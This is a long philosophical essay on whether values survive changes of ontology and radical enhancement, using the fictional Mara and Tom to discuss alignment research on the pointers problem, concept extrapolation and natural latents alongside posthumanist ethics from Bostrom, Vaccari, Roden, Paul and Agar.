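A mind's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. We hold our values in terms of some ontology, and a better one may contain nothing that matches what we valued. People who write about artificial intelligence call this an ontological crisis. *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of believers who lose their faith in God and find that their goals no longer make sense. The problem can arise even if Mara's words keep their meanings. For example, she may conclude that souls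 don't exist while still meaning by "soul" what she meant on Friday.

Most values survive such discoveries easily. Parents who learn that children are made of atoms still care about them. Souls are a harder case because Mara thought that Tom's soul made him the same person he was as a child, made him matter as much as any king, and would outlive his body. In her new ontology, his memories might make him the same person and his capacity to suffer might make him matter as much, but nothing lets him outlive his body. *Secrets of the eliminati* describes two options for people who give up on souls. They can reduce mental states to smaller parts or stop talking about mental states. Mara may need to do some of each. If Tom is then copied, on Friday she would have asked which copy had his soul, but now she can't use his memories to choose between the copies because both have them.

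### Caring about things you cannot observe

Mara might try to avoid the problem by valuing only what she can see and hear. She could aim to see Tom smile, and she can recognise a smile whatever she thinks people are made of. But she wants Tom to be happy, and people can smile when they are miserable.

In *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. A latent variable is something a mind infers rather than observes directly, such as another person's happiness. Even trees are latent variables, since our eyes receive only light. You can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, although you may never find out. Merely believing that she is happy would not fulfill that hope.

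Wentworth imagines an AI that shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. One world has a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news, but the pictures don't show it, so you rank that world as highly as the others. If the AI learns your values from your rankings, it may conclude that you mainly object to seeing mass graves in news photographs.

One remedy is to have the AI pursue what you actually care about, whatever you believe about it, but Wentworth asks what it should do if you care about the happiness of ghosts. You want the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, but none exist. His "pointers problem" is to work out which things in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in your model, and what "correspond" means. If the AI relies on your model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but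 if it uses a better one, your values may no longer be defined in it.

Some concepts correspond to something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees. "Tree" would therefore probably survive a change of concepts, while "ghost" would not. It is less clear whether "friend" or "content" would.

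Wentworth took the name of the problem from Abram Demski, who distinguishes it from several others: people can't evaluate whole worlds, a helper may wrongly infer what people want from what they do, and changing people's values may be easier than satisfying them. Versions of these difficulties already arose with Mara's note. Even if we solved them all, two minds could still have different ontologies.

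Demski's example is depression. We tend to think of it as one hidden thing that causes sleeplessness, tiredness and low mood, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans couldn't grasp this and asked for a cure from an AI that modelled every symptom and every link between them but had no concept of depression. The AI shouldn't just convince people that their depression is gone, or go back to their cruder model. Demski points out that there may be no good translation, and he would rather the AI recognised this than used the least bad one.

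He also considers people who explain honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives as ways of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would presumably find something else to live by. But they might not trust that reaction in advance, any more than you would trust the first plan you made after a bereavement. So predicting what Mara will care about once she stops believing in souls would not show that she had translated her old value correctly.

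Demski suggests relying on models that track what a person cares about, as judged by her own standards. You can trust an excellent psychiatrist to recognise depression better than you can, even if you couldn't follow her theory. Similarly, Mara could ask on Friday whether she would trust her later self to tell when Tom is content. The suggestion helps less with souls, because it is unclear what would make someone a good judge of them.

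Wentworth and Demski were writing about machines that help humans, whereas Mara's two ontologies belong to one person at different times. The mismatch is the same in both cases, but an AI has to infer a person's concepts largely from her behaviour, while Mara can remember hers and may recall exactly what used to make her call Tom content. If an AI mistranslates a human value, humans still have their old concepts and can complain, but Mara may no longer have the concepts she would need to notice her own mistake, in which case Tom will have to catch it.

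### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents a mathematical method for translating values. It considers an agent with a simple model of its surroundings, made up of a finite number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces sensations with some probability. The agent assigns a value to every state. It then adopts a better model with different states, and the values it assigned to the old states don't apply to the new ones.

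De Blanc looks for a map from each new state to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state matches one old state with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. He also looks for a second map that goes the other way, and judges the pair by how well each model can simulate the other. This works as follows:

1. Start with a new state and translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
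3. Translate the prediction back into the new model.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
5. Do the same in the opposite direction, and compare the sensations that the two models predict as well.

The best maps are the ones that make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His program matched the two ends, and the places next to them, to their old counterparts. It matched the new middle place to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still values the right end at 1 and everywhere else at 0, as we would expect.

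This example is easy partly because the place the agent wants to be exists in both models. If the agent had wanted to be in the second place from the left, the same map would have given the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5, and it is harder to say whether those values are correct.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. His search found several maps that it couldn't improve by small changes, and he reports the best result from ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions, and de Blanc leaves it to others to extend the method to agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. That is a serious limitation for Mara, who may have new senses and can do new things, such as merging.

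### Translating "my friend is content"

If U gives the values of the old states, de Blanc's method gives each new state s′ this value:

> U′(s′) = the sum, over every old state s, of P(s | s′) × U(s)

Here P(s | s′) is the probability that the map matches the new state s′ to the old state s. Suppose that on Friday Mara values "my friend is content" at 10 and "my friend is not content" at 0. After her enhancement, she divides Tom's moods into conditions he has no names for, rather than into content and not content. We can call three of these conditions K, L and M.

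| Tom's condition | Probability that it matches "content" | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 | 10 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | 5 |
| M | 0 | 0 × 10 + 1 × 0 | 0 |

K and M are straightforward. The 5 for L comes from a 0.5 that measures how well an old concept fits a new one. It isn't the value of an even chance that Tom is content, because Mara may know everything about Tom's condition and have nothing left to discover about whether he "really" is content. Half a sandwich may be worth half as much as a whole one, but half a bridge is worth almost nothing, and the formula doesn't specify which of these L resembles.

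Now suppose a new technology can put Tom in a fourth condition, N, which no human has ever been in. Mara finds two maps that agree about K, L and M and let the two models simulate each other equally well. The first matches N to contentment with a probability of 0.8, which makes N worth 8, and the second with a probability of 0.2, which makes it worth 2. If Tom is in L, which is worth 5, Mara should move him to N if she uses the first map but not if she uses the second. She can't use the formula to choose between the maps, because she needs a map to apply it.

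She could take the average, but that is also 5, so it gives her no reason to move him or to leave him where he is. The average also depends on how she counts maps. If she found another equally good map that gave N a value of 8, the average would rise to 6 and she would move him, although she had learned nothing new about Tom.

More evidence might show that one map makes slightly better predictions. But the improvement might come from better predicting when Tom goes to bed, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether N is good for him. De Blanc's criterion favors maps that preserve the old model's behavior, but a map could do that very well and still lose whatever made contentment worth wanting.

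### Keep the nearest match

Yudkowsky's recommended default in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should feel about the new thing as you felt about the old one.

Yudkowsky imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing bouncing particles doesn't make them feel warm, so they might despair at living in a universe with no real heat. He thinks they should instead conclude that this motion is the heat they always valued. Similarly, someone who learns that a sock is just woven threads hasn't lost a sock. One way to find the right attitude is to ask what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it.

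This is advice about what to value, and consistency alone doesn't require anyone to follow it. Someone who stops caring about warmth can be consistent, and so can someone who values moving particles, though neither would want to become the other. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to people who are still confused and undecided. He expects them to find it more sensible to keep the value than to end up caring about nothing.

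The default works best when the old thing turns out to be exactly one new thing. Yudkowsky recognises that the default would be harder to apply if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single kind of warmth. On discovering that the two were different, they might decide to value both, or they might feel differently about one of them. Mara's concept of a soul raises the same difficulty, because she used it for whatever made Tom the same person, gave him his importance and survived his death.

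When someone gives up a theory about what makes something valuable, Yudkowsky sometimes recommends returning to the feelings she had before she adopted it, rather than looking for the nearest match. For example, people once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth valuable should go back to how she felt about warmth before she adopted the theory, instead of valuing electricity because it is the most similar fluid. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and who then loses her faith, can return to the moral feelings that the theory was supposed to explain, instead of searching for the most godlike being available.

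Mara might do this with souls. If she loved Tom first and only later learned to describe what she loved as his soul, she can drop the description and go on loving him. But false beliefs can also lead people to values they would be right to keep. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology, including the idea that God created all souls equal, seems to have helped produce opposition to slavery. If Mara discards everything she came to believe because she believed in souls, she may discard her belief that Tom matters as much as she does. Yudkowsky doesn't settle how much of a person's moral theory to keep, and an enhanced mind more capable than everyone else would have an obvious interest in the answer.

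Some minds may have no earlier feeling to return to when their concepts change. Yudkowsky's example is aliens who instinctively feel that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. When they begin to doubt her, they might settle for a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. He thinks they would probably just ask the queen what to do.

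### Extend the value case by case

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, focuses more on extending a concept to situations nobody had in mind. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discusses "model splintering", in which the concepts used to build a model stop working. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, describe the remedy in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) as safely extending a concept or goal from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. They call this value extrapolation when they are extending a value.

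Armstrong's slides for *"Generalised" models* include a human example, a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. He could then serve Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together. In the early 1990s communist rule collapsed and Croatia left Yugoslavia, so he had to choose. His feelings may have been strong, but he might never have had a preference among the three. Armstrong calls such preferences strong but underdefined. If that is right, we could not have learned what he "really" wanted in 1992 by studying him in 1985, however closely.

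The slides also mention "women should be protected" and "happiness is important". A man who wanted to protect women when they couldn't vote or easily earn a living might have wanted them to be safe or to depend on men. Once women became more independent, he had to discover or decide which he cared about. Mara's technology could similarly separate two parts of happiness, enjoying life and wanting it to continue, so that Tom could have either without the other.

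Mara could treat N in this way by asking whether Tom wants to return to N after leaving it, whether he remembers it fondly, and whether he still takes an interest in his sister while he is in it. De Blanc's maps use such facts only when they improve predictions, but Mara can treat some of them as mattering in themselves. She might conclude that N is worth 7 and use that verdict when she judges the next strange condition.

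This resembles the way judges extend old laws to new inventions, and it has the same weakness. Each decision becomes a precedent, so the order of the cases could affect Mara's values, just as the order of her enhancements could. She also has to use her new concepts to judge whether an extension is reasonable. According to the series of posts also called *Concept Extrapolation*, humans have this skill only to a certain degree, and the new situation may be so extreme that the old concept hardly makes sense in it, as when defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

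### Use concepts that other minds would share

Mara would have less to translate if her later self were bound to have some of the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope for this. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides it into three claims:

1. Distant parts of the world mostly affect one another in ways that a short summary can capture.
2. Many different kinds of mind will come to use these summaries, because they are so useful.
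3. The summaries match things that humans recognise.

Temperature is an example of such a summary. To predict what will happen when a hot pan touches a cold plate, you need their temperatures but not the position of every particle.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related theorem. They consider two minds that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them using different latent variables. They ask when one mind can be sure that the other's concepts contain enough information to recover its own. The answer involves two conditions:

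- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent variable, learning about one part of the world tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent variable from either part alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a "natural latent". For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you almost no information about the details of another that is far enough away.

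Suppose Tom thinks in terms of temperature and Mara doesn't, but her concepts account for everything that two portions of a gas have in common. Tom can work out the temperature from either portion, so the temperature is one of the things they have in common. Mara's concepts must therefore determine the temperature, even if she has no word for it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Tom's latent variable meets the mediation condition, he can be sure of recovering it from any adequate explanation Mara might use only if it also meets the redundancy condition. Mara's explanation could be a complete description of one portion of the gas, which would trivially satisfy the mediation condition, so Tom must be able to recover his variable from either portion alone.

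The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only roughly met. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin a thousand times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another thousand flips. The two results will usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair. They calculate that someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

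They suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their concepts will survive into theories that nobody has thought of yet. Mara could do the same check for her note on Friday and use only the concepts that pass. For example, if Tom's behaviour at work and his behaviour at home in the same week are each enough to tell whether he is content, then any later theory of hers that fully explains how the two are related must also contain that information.

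But if Tom hides his unhappiness at work, she can't tell from his behaviour there whether he is content, and the guarantee no longer applies. This is a serious problem because the pointers problem arose from caring about what goes on inside people who look the same from the outside. The values that are hardest to observe are the least likely to pass the test. The theorem also requires the two minds to make the same predictions about what they observe. An enhanced Mara would often predict Tom's behaviour better than any human could, so the theorem applies only where human predictions were already right. Even there, it guarantees only that she could work out whether Tom is content, not that she would care.

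Whether many kinds of mind share concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the things the words refer to, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts humans can recognise. But babies have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them, and many of these networks learned from text and pictures that humans produced. One reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objects that different languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though human minds are almost identical. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

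*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through the tests. So the theorem may be correct and still give us little evidence about whether Mara's moral concepts will survive.

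A reader of that post suggests adding honesty to the list. People who put out poisoned bait deceive the ants that mistake it for food, but we wouldn't normally call these people dishonest. The reader suspects this is because we don't see ants as beings we communicate with, and worries that honesty makes sense only between minds at a similar level that trade with one another. Another reader contrasts an ambush in war with a false surrender. Both deceive the enemy, but the false surrender seems worse because both sides want surrender to remain possible.

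If these readers are right, Mara could understand exactly what Tom means by "honest" and still decide that misleading him is more like baiting a trap than lying. Tom could remind her that he, unlike any ant, has relied on her word. She promised to help him move house, and he booked a van because he believed her.

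## Can values we do not understand give us reasons now?

Suppose that on Friday Mara still hasn't decided whether to accept the enhancement. Some of her friends have already merged. They tell her that their life contains something wonderful, which they call "vael", and that nobody can explain it to an unmerged person. Does vael give her a reason to join them?

In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom defends two theses. The first is that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and the second is that most people alive today could benefit from taking up some posthuman way of living. The second doesn't follow from the first. Being Joseph Haydn may have been good, but turning into Haydn could be bad for Joe Bloggs if Bloggs stopped existing in the process or had to break a commitment to his wife. Bostrom accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched,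 and he sets aside costs, risks and effects on society.

Bostrom thinks we can make out the "nearer shores" of posthuman life but not the distant ones. His evidence about the nearer ones comes from people at the top of the human range. Old people in fair health overwhelmingly choose to go on living, and gifted musicians seem at least as keen as anyone else to become more musical. It would be odd if further improvement stopped being worthwhile exactly where the human range ends. He admits that his evidence about talent is anecdotal, and that gifted musicians may have cared more about music from the start.

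Bostrom offers an analogy for the distant shores. A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that such a large region probably contains resources of enormous value. Bostrom says that the range of possible posthuman lives is also far larger than the range of human ones, which is some reason to expect great values there. But a large region probably also contains unfamiliar diseases. The analogy supports the first thesis, that very good lives exist somewhere in that range, but Mara can't use it to decide which direction to take.

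### Vaccari's reply

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that posthumanity gives us no reason to do anything. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The only morally compelling reason for humanity to become posthuman would be that posthumans will be better off.
2. To judge that they will be, we must be able to imagine them as continuous with us, as persons who live in the same moral world.
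3. We also need values that enough people share, or we can't predict where the process will lead.
4. But people will choose enhancements for many different reasons, and posthumanity is whatever results from all their choices together. Nobody can calculate that.
5. An unknown can't be a reason.
6. So the supposed benefits of posthumanity give us no reason to pursue it.

Bostrom makes the second step harder by emphasising how far posthumans would surpass us. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, quotes Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", whose posthuman narrator claims to feel something as far beyond human feeling as its thoughts are beyond human thought. Yet transhumanists hope to become such beings, so, as Porter points out, they need humans to be able to cross that gap.

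The fourth step raises a problem beyond the difficulty of forecasting. Even if we could predict what people will choose, we couldn't infer that they will be glad of the result. Vaccari quotes I. Glenn Cohen's example of a hundred people in identical situations who compete for money, jobs and partners. If fifty of them enhance themselves and take a larger share, the rest have to do the same to keep up. Everyone may end up enhanced, including people who never wanted to be.

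### Four foundations

Vaccari finds four theories of value in Bostrom's writings that might provide the continuity and agreement his case requires, and rejects all of them.

The "counterfactual" theory compares whole lives by how good they are for the people living them. Someone who dies painfully at 15 after years of poverty and isolation has a worse life than someone who reaches 80 after a life full of love and achievement. Vaccari allows that such comparisons might help with a particular decision, such as which child to have. But we can't extend them across many generations, because we don't know which lives that child will be comparing when she chooses traits for her own children.

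The second theory is that capacities such as memory and intelligence have intrinsic value, since most of us would want more of them even if everyone else had more too. Vaccari answers that even if memory is good in itself, it doesn't follow that more memory is better. He also borrows an example from a book by Buchanan and three colleagues, in which Cynthia has the empathy of an excellent social worker and uses it to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees. Bostrom can reply that a capacity, like money, may be good because it normally helps, even though money sometimes gets people robbed. This seems right for health and memory in familiar circumstances, but it is harder to say what would normally help a merged mind. Bostrom deals with this by stipulating a society that suits its posthuman members about as well as ours suits us, though he says he isn't predicting one.

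Bostrom also appeals to values that many people share. Vaccari objects that popularity doesn't make something good, and he doubts that these values are so widely shared. He cites Ida, who observes that people in Japan and other Asian countries with Buddhist and Confucian traditions have mostly responded to transhumanist ideas with hostility or indifference.

Vaccari calls the last foundation "absolute" value, which is an odd name because it includes Bostrom's use of Lewis's theory, and Lewis ties values to what a particular person is disposed to want. Vaccari repeats Agar's objection that posthumans with a keener sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in dog excrement, and that this gives parents today no reason to alter their children so that they enjoy it too. A follower of Lewis can answer that value depends on what *we* would want to want, not on what beings with a different sense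 of smell enjoy. But that is as hard for us to find out as it is for Mara in the merging case.

Vaccari's best point here is that we have no way to rank the lives in Bostrom's larger range, even if the range as a whole contains great values. It includes lives with gills, wings, or eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum.

### Is an unknown ever a reason?

An unknown can't be a reason if we know nothing at all about it, but we often know something about a thing without knowing what it is like. In Vaccari's own example, I may have no idea what kite-surfing is like and still agree to try it because it is safe, I like the idea of flying, and I enjoy taking risks. Likewise, you have a reason to open a wrapped present if you know it comes from a friend with good taste, even though you don't know what is inside. So vael may still give Mara a reason even though she doesn't know what it is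 like, but she needs to know something else that makes it likely to be good for her.

Vaccari says that his conclusion applies equally to people who oppose enhancement because they foresee an appalling posthuman future. This should make us suspicious of the premise that only known outcomes give us reasons. Suppose a stranger offers Mara a button that will change everyone in town in ways nobody can predict. She has a good reason not to press it, even though she can't name one thing that would go wrong. Her neighbours' lives are going tolerably well, and a random change to something that works is more likely to damage it than improve it. If ignorance can count against an action in this way, the premise is false.

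Vaccari's argument is more convincing as an objection to a plan for the whole species than as an objection to Bostrom's two theses, which concern what could be good for particular people. He mainly criticises the idea that humanity should direct its own evolution over many generations for the sake of where that will lead. Anyone who asks others to fund such a project and accept its risks should be able to argue that the benefits will probably exceed the harms, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Vaccari would rather evaluate each enhancement separately, and he notes that Bostrom recommended something similar in a 2009 essay with Julian Savulescu.

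### Roden: make them, then judge them

The philosopher David Roden also thinks that we can't evaluate posthumans in advance, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) starts from the "Wide Human", the network of humans and everything that both depends on them and helps keep the network going, including languages, cities, farm animals and toothbrushes. Under his disconnection thesis, a posthuman is something that originated in this network and has left it because of technical change, or a descendant of such a thing. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) puts this in terms of independent agency, so a robot still counts as part of the network as long as its existence depends on its functions for humans.

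On this definition, Mara isn't posthuman as long as she depends on the town's institutions and contributes to them, however fast she thinks. A swarm of machines that escaped and maintained itself would be posthuman even if it were less intelligent than she is. The definition leaves open how strange posthumans would be.

Human beliefs and desires have contents we can state in sentences. Roden thinks that minds that shared their thoughts directly might stop using language and think in a different format. They might also have experiences without any sense of being a continuing subject who has them, a possibility he takes from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, says that moral ideas such as autonomy and responsibility would not apply to a mind like that. Bostrom's second thesis would also be hard to apply.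 If merging turned Mara into a mind with no sense of having a life that could go better or worse, it is unclear how merging could be good *for* her.

This leads to what Roden calls the "posthuman impasse". People who develop powerful technologies ought to consider what they might produce, but they may be unable to evaluate it. His 2013 paper offers a way out. A disconnection would have no precedent, so we couldn't work out its morally important features from the starting conditions. We could judge the result only after letting the process run. Since we have an interest in judging it, we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

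Roden considers the objection that we should be cautious about something so dangerous. He replies that a rule against every action with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give up a technology. A milder rule would require some evidence of harm before forbidding an action, but in his view that evidence won't exist until a disconnection is close. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), he also argued that precaution makes sense only when we know the worst case, and that here we can't know it.

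But Tom doesn't need to know the worst case to be cautious. The possibility that disconnected minds might kill him is enough, and Roden agrees that some disconnections could be very bad for humans. Wanting to find something out is also only one interest among many. Eating an unfamiliar mushroom may be the only way to learn how it tastes, but it is still sensible to leave it alone. If we wanted to evaluate the decision to create posthumans, an evaluation we can make only after creating them comes too late to help us decide.

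### Paul on becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul raises a similar problem about more ordinary choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach you something you could not have learned any other way and also change what you care about. Having a first child may be one. She also imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted. They say they love it, and that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

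The standard way to choose rationally is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and weight that estimate by the outcome's probability. Paul argues that when a choice depends on what a life would be like for you, you can't do this for a life whose central experiences you have never had, because you don't know what value to assign it. You can't infer the value from your vampire friends' enthusiasm, because they now have vampires' tastes. Mara has the same problem with her merged friends, who may love vael because it is wonderful or because merging makes people love whatever merged minds have.

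Bostrom compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. The comparison is helpful because a child can still see that adults in love are often happy by standards she already has, that they are sometimes miserable, and that most of them don't wish they had never felt it. Mara can similarly observe whether her merged friends still visit people who are ill, whether any of them ask to separate again, and whether the group lets them. This won't show her what vael is like, but it will give her evidence about whether she could accept the life that contains it.

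We can judge some outcomes without knowing what they are like to experience. For example, we know that we should avoid being eaten by a shark. If Mara learned that merged minds torture outsiders for entertainment, she would have a conclusive reason to refuse, however wonderful vael was. Paul's argument is therefore strongest when all the options are decent by Mara's current standards and differ mainly in how it feels to live them.

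Paul suggests that we can choose rationally in such cases by asking instead whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become. Mara can answer that on Friday, because she knows whether she is curious. But curiosity would support becoming a vampire just as much as merging, and a person who isn't curious would have no reason to do either.

### Could a mind's values be completely alien?

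Donald Davidson's work on interpretation suggests a limit on how strange a mind with values can be. Suppose Tom meets a descendant of merged minds and doesn't know its language. It makes the same sound whenever rain begins to fall. Tom can take the sound to mean "it's raining" only if he assumes the creature has noticed the rain and believes it is raining. If he assumed that most of its beliefs were false, the sound could mean anything. So to translate anything, he has to suppose that most of what it believes is true and consistent by his own standards. He learns about its desires in a similar way. When it moves under a roof, he infers that it wants to stay dry, because he supposes it knows what roofs do.

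Davidson would say that if no set of beliefs and desires makes sense of what the creature does, Tom has no grounds for thinking it believes or wants anything. Tom could therefore never justifiably say both that a being has values and that all of its thought is unintelligible to him. If this is right, Vaccari's demand for some continuity between us and posthumans is easier to meet than it looks, because we would have a great deal in common with any being we could recognise as having values.

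However, most of what we would have in common might be dull. A mind could agree with Tom about rain, roofs and other everyday matters and still think it right to kill him. Street's Caligula is intelligible, but understanding him doesn't make his values any more acceptable. A mind could also have some values that Tom grasps only in outline. Someone who is tone-deaf can tell that musicians care about something, because they practise for it, argue about it and travel a long way to hear it, but he doesn't hear what they hear. Vael might be like that for Mara.

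Roden replies that Davidson's argument shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not necessarily by us. If a single sentence of their language took ninety years to say, somebody might understand it, but Tom would not live long enough to hear it. Roden also denies that a fixed human essence permanently limits what people can understand. With the right technology, humans might learn to follow thoughts they cannot follow now. But if Tom did so, the technology would have altered him, and his neighbours would have to decide whether to trust his reports.

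In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objects to the idea that what exists is limited to what we can understand. He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand Maxwell's equations, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. A follower of Davidson could accept this example, because these people share a great many ordinary beliefs with us. Tom seems likely to stand in a similar relation to an enhanced mind, agreeing with it broadly about everyday things but unable to understand whole subjects that it can.

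Minds that have given up language are a harder case. Davidson thought that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that it could be mistaken, and that it can understand this only if it shares a language with others. If he is right, a mind that thought in some other format would have no beliefs, and perhaps nothing we should call values either. Roden regards this as one way our descendants might cease to be human. Mara would have to establish that such a mind has values before she could ask whether they give her a reason.

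A person who can tell that someone else values something doesn't necessarily have a reason to pursue it herself. A tone-deaf man has a reason not to talk through a concert, because other people are enjoying it, but their enjoyment doesn't give him a reason to buy a ticket.

### Exploring without a destination

Mara has a reason to pursue vael only if it is connected to something she already cares about, and a value pointer can provide that connection. On Friday she can care about whatever she would want to want if she could fully imagine it. Bostrom uses this idea in "Transhumanist Values" to argue that unfamiliar values may already be ours. Mara doesn't know whether vael is one of the values her pointer picks out. But if she cares about whatever it picks out, she has a reason to find out what that is and not to destroy her chance of pursuing it. Similarly, someone who hears that a great-aunt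 has mentioned him in her will has a reason to look for the will and not to burn it, but he shouldn't spend money he may not have inherited.

A simplified example shows how this can favour exploring over committing. Suppose Mara is offered ten enhancements that she can't tell apart beforehand. Her present life is worth 10 units a year to her. Nine of the enhancements would reduce that to 8, and one would raise it to 20. If she has to pick one at random and keep it for fifty years, she can expect 9.2 units a year, or 460 in total, compared with 500 if she refuses them all. Now suppose she knows just as little at the start but can try each for a year and keep the best. Even if she finds the good one last, she gets nine years at 8 and forty-one years at 20, which comes to 892.

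The calculation assumes that Mara can put these lives on a single scale once she has lived them, which Roden would not take for granted. It also assumes that none of the ten is a disaster, and that after each trial she can go back and would choose to if she ought to. Her willingness to go back is the most doubtful assumption, because an enhancement that changed her desires might make her want to stay even if her life had become worse by Friday's standards.

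Having someone who stays behind would help. Roden suggests that disconnection, like the formation of a new species, might happen by degrees, and that some minds might think in both the old format and the new one. If Mara copies herself, one copy could merge for a year while the other stays in town with Tom and the note. When the merged copy comes back and says that vael is worth more than friendship, the one who stayed can question her about it in the terms they both used on Friday. The pointer gives both of them a reason to have that conversation, but the Mara who stayed has no reason to merge unless the conversation gives her one.

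## Is it reasonable to prefer our own values to those of more capable minds?

Suppose the merged copy of Mara explains vael well enough for the Mara who stayed behind to see why anyone would want it. She also learns that merged minds care much more about harmony within the group than about friendship between two people. They reason better than she does and have thought carefully about friendship, but she still prefers it to group harmony. Is her preference reasonable, or is it like a child's preference for sweets over dinner?

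It depends partly on what she is claiming. Consider a man who wants his grandchildren to speak Welsh. He might believe any of three things:

1. Welsh is the best language.
2. Welsh is his family's language.
3. If Welsh died out, the world would lose something valuable.

A man might teach Welsh because he thinks it is better than English, because it is his own language, or because its disappearance would be a loss. If a linguist convinced him that Welsh is no better than English, he could go on teaching it for the other two reasons. Someone might likewise prefer her own values because she believes they are correct, because they are hers, or because their disappearance would be a loss. When better reasoners disagree with her, their disagreement is evidence mainly about whether her values are correct.

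### Goods for beings like us

In *Humanity's End*, Agar argues that the value of an experience can depend on the species of whoever has it, and that this gives us a strong reason to remain human. This argument is separate from his argument about moral status. He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take our abilities far beyond current human limits, such as Einstein's intellect or Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes Agar's definition of "species relativism", which is roughly the view that members of one species may be right to value a way of living that has no value for members of another.

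Agar's example comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people" replace humans. Pod people have no emotions, don't miss them, and mainly want to convert everyone else. Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar thinks being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but that it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. So Mara could refuse to merge without thinking that merged minds have made a mistake.

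Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, describes what radical enhancement might cut us off from. He borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) illustrates with chess. Prize money is an external good because chess is only a means of getting it, while working out a strategy is an internal good because you do it in the course of playing. A player with a brain chip that found the best move for her would win more prizes but lose the pleasure of finding it herself. Agar concludes that we should judge an enhancement by human standards as well as by how much it improves an ability.

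A review of the book, Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement*, objects that this example assumes nobody with a chip would bring ingenuity of their own to the game. That seems right. If Mara thought faster but still had to work out her moves, she would keep the internal goods, at least against opponents who could challenge her. Agar's example is more convincing against enhancements that do the activity for us.

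Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for species relativism to support many conclusions. People nearly everywhere love their children and want their society to survive, but beyond some minimum their values vary a great deal. The values they do share might not include wanting to remain human, and might even favour enhancement, since many people resent ageing and would like to be able to do more.

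Davies keeps Agar's argument but applies it to individuals instead of species. He imagines a young radical who fears she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. A ruthless capitalist's values are still human, but she has a reason to resist adopting them, perhaps by making it harder for her older self to act on them. Her reason depends on how important her present values are to her. Davies's version suits Mara better than Agar's because she doesn't have to decide whether merged minds belong to her species.

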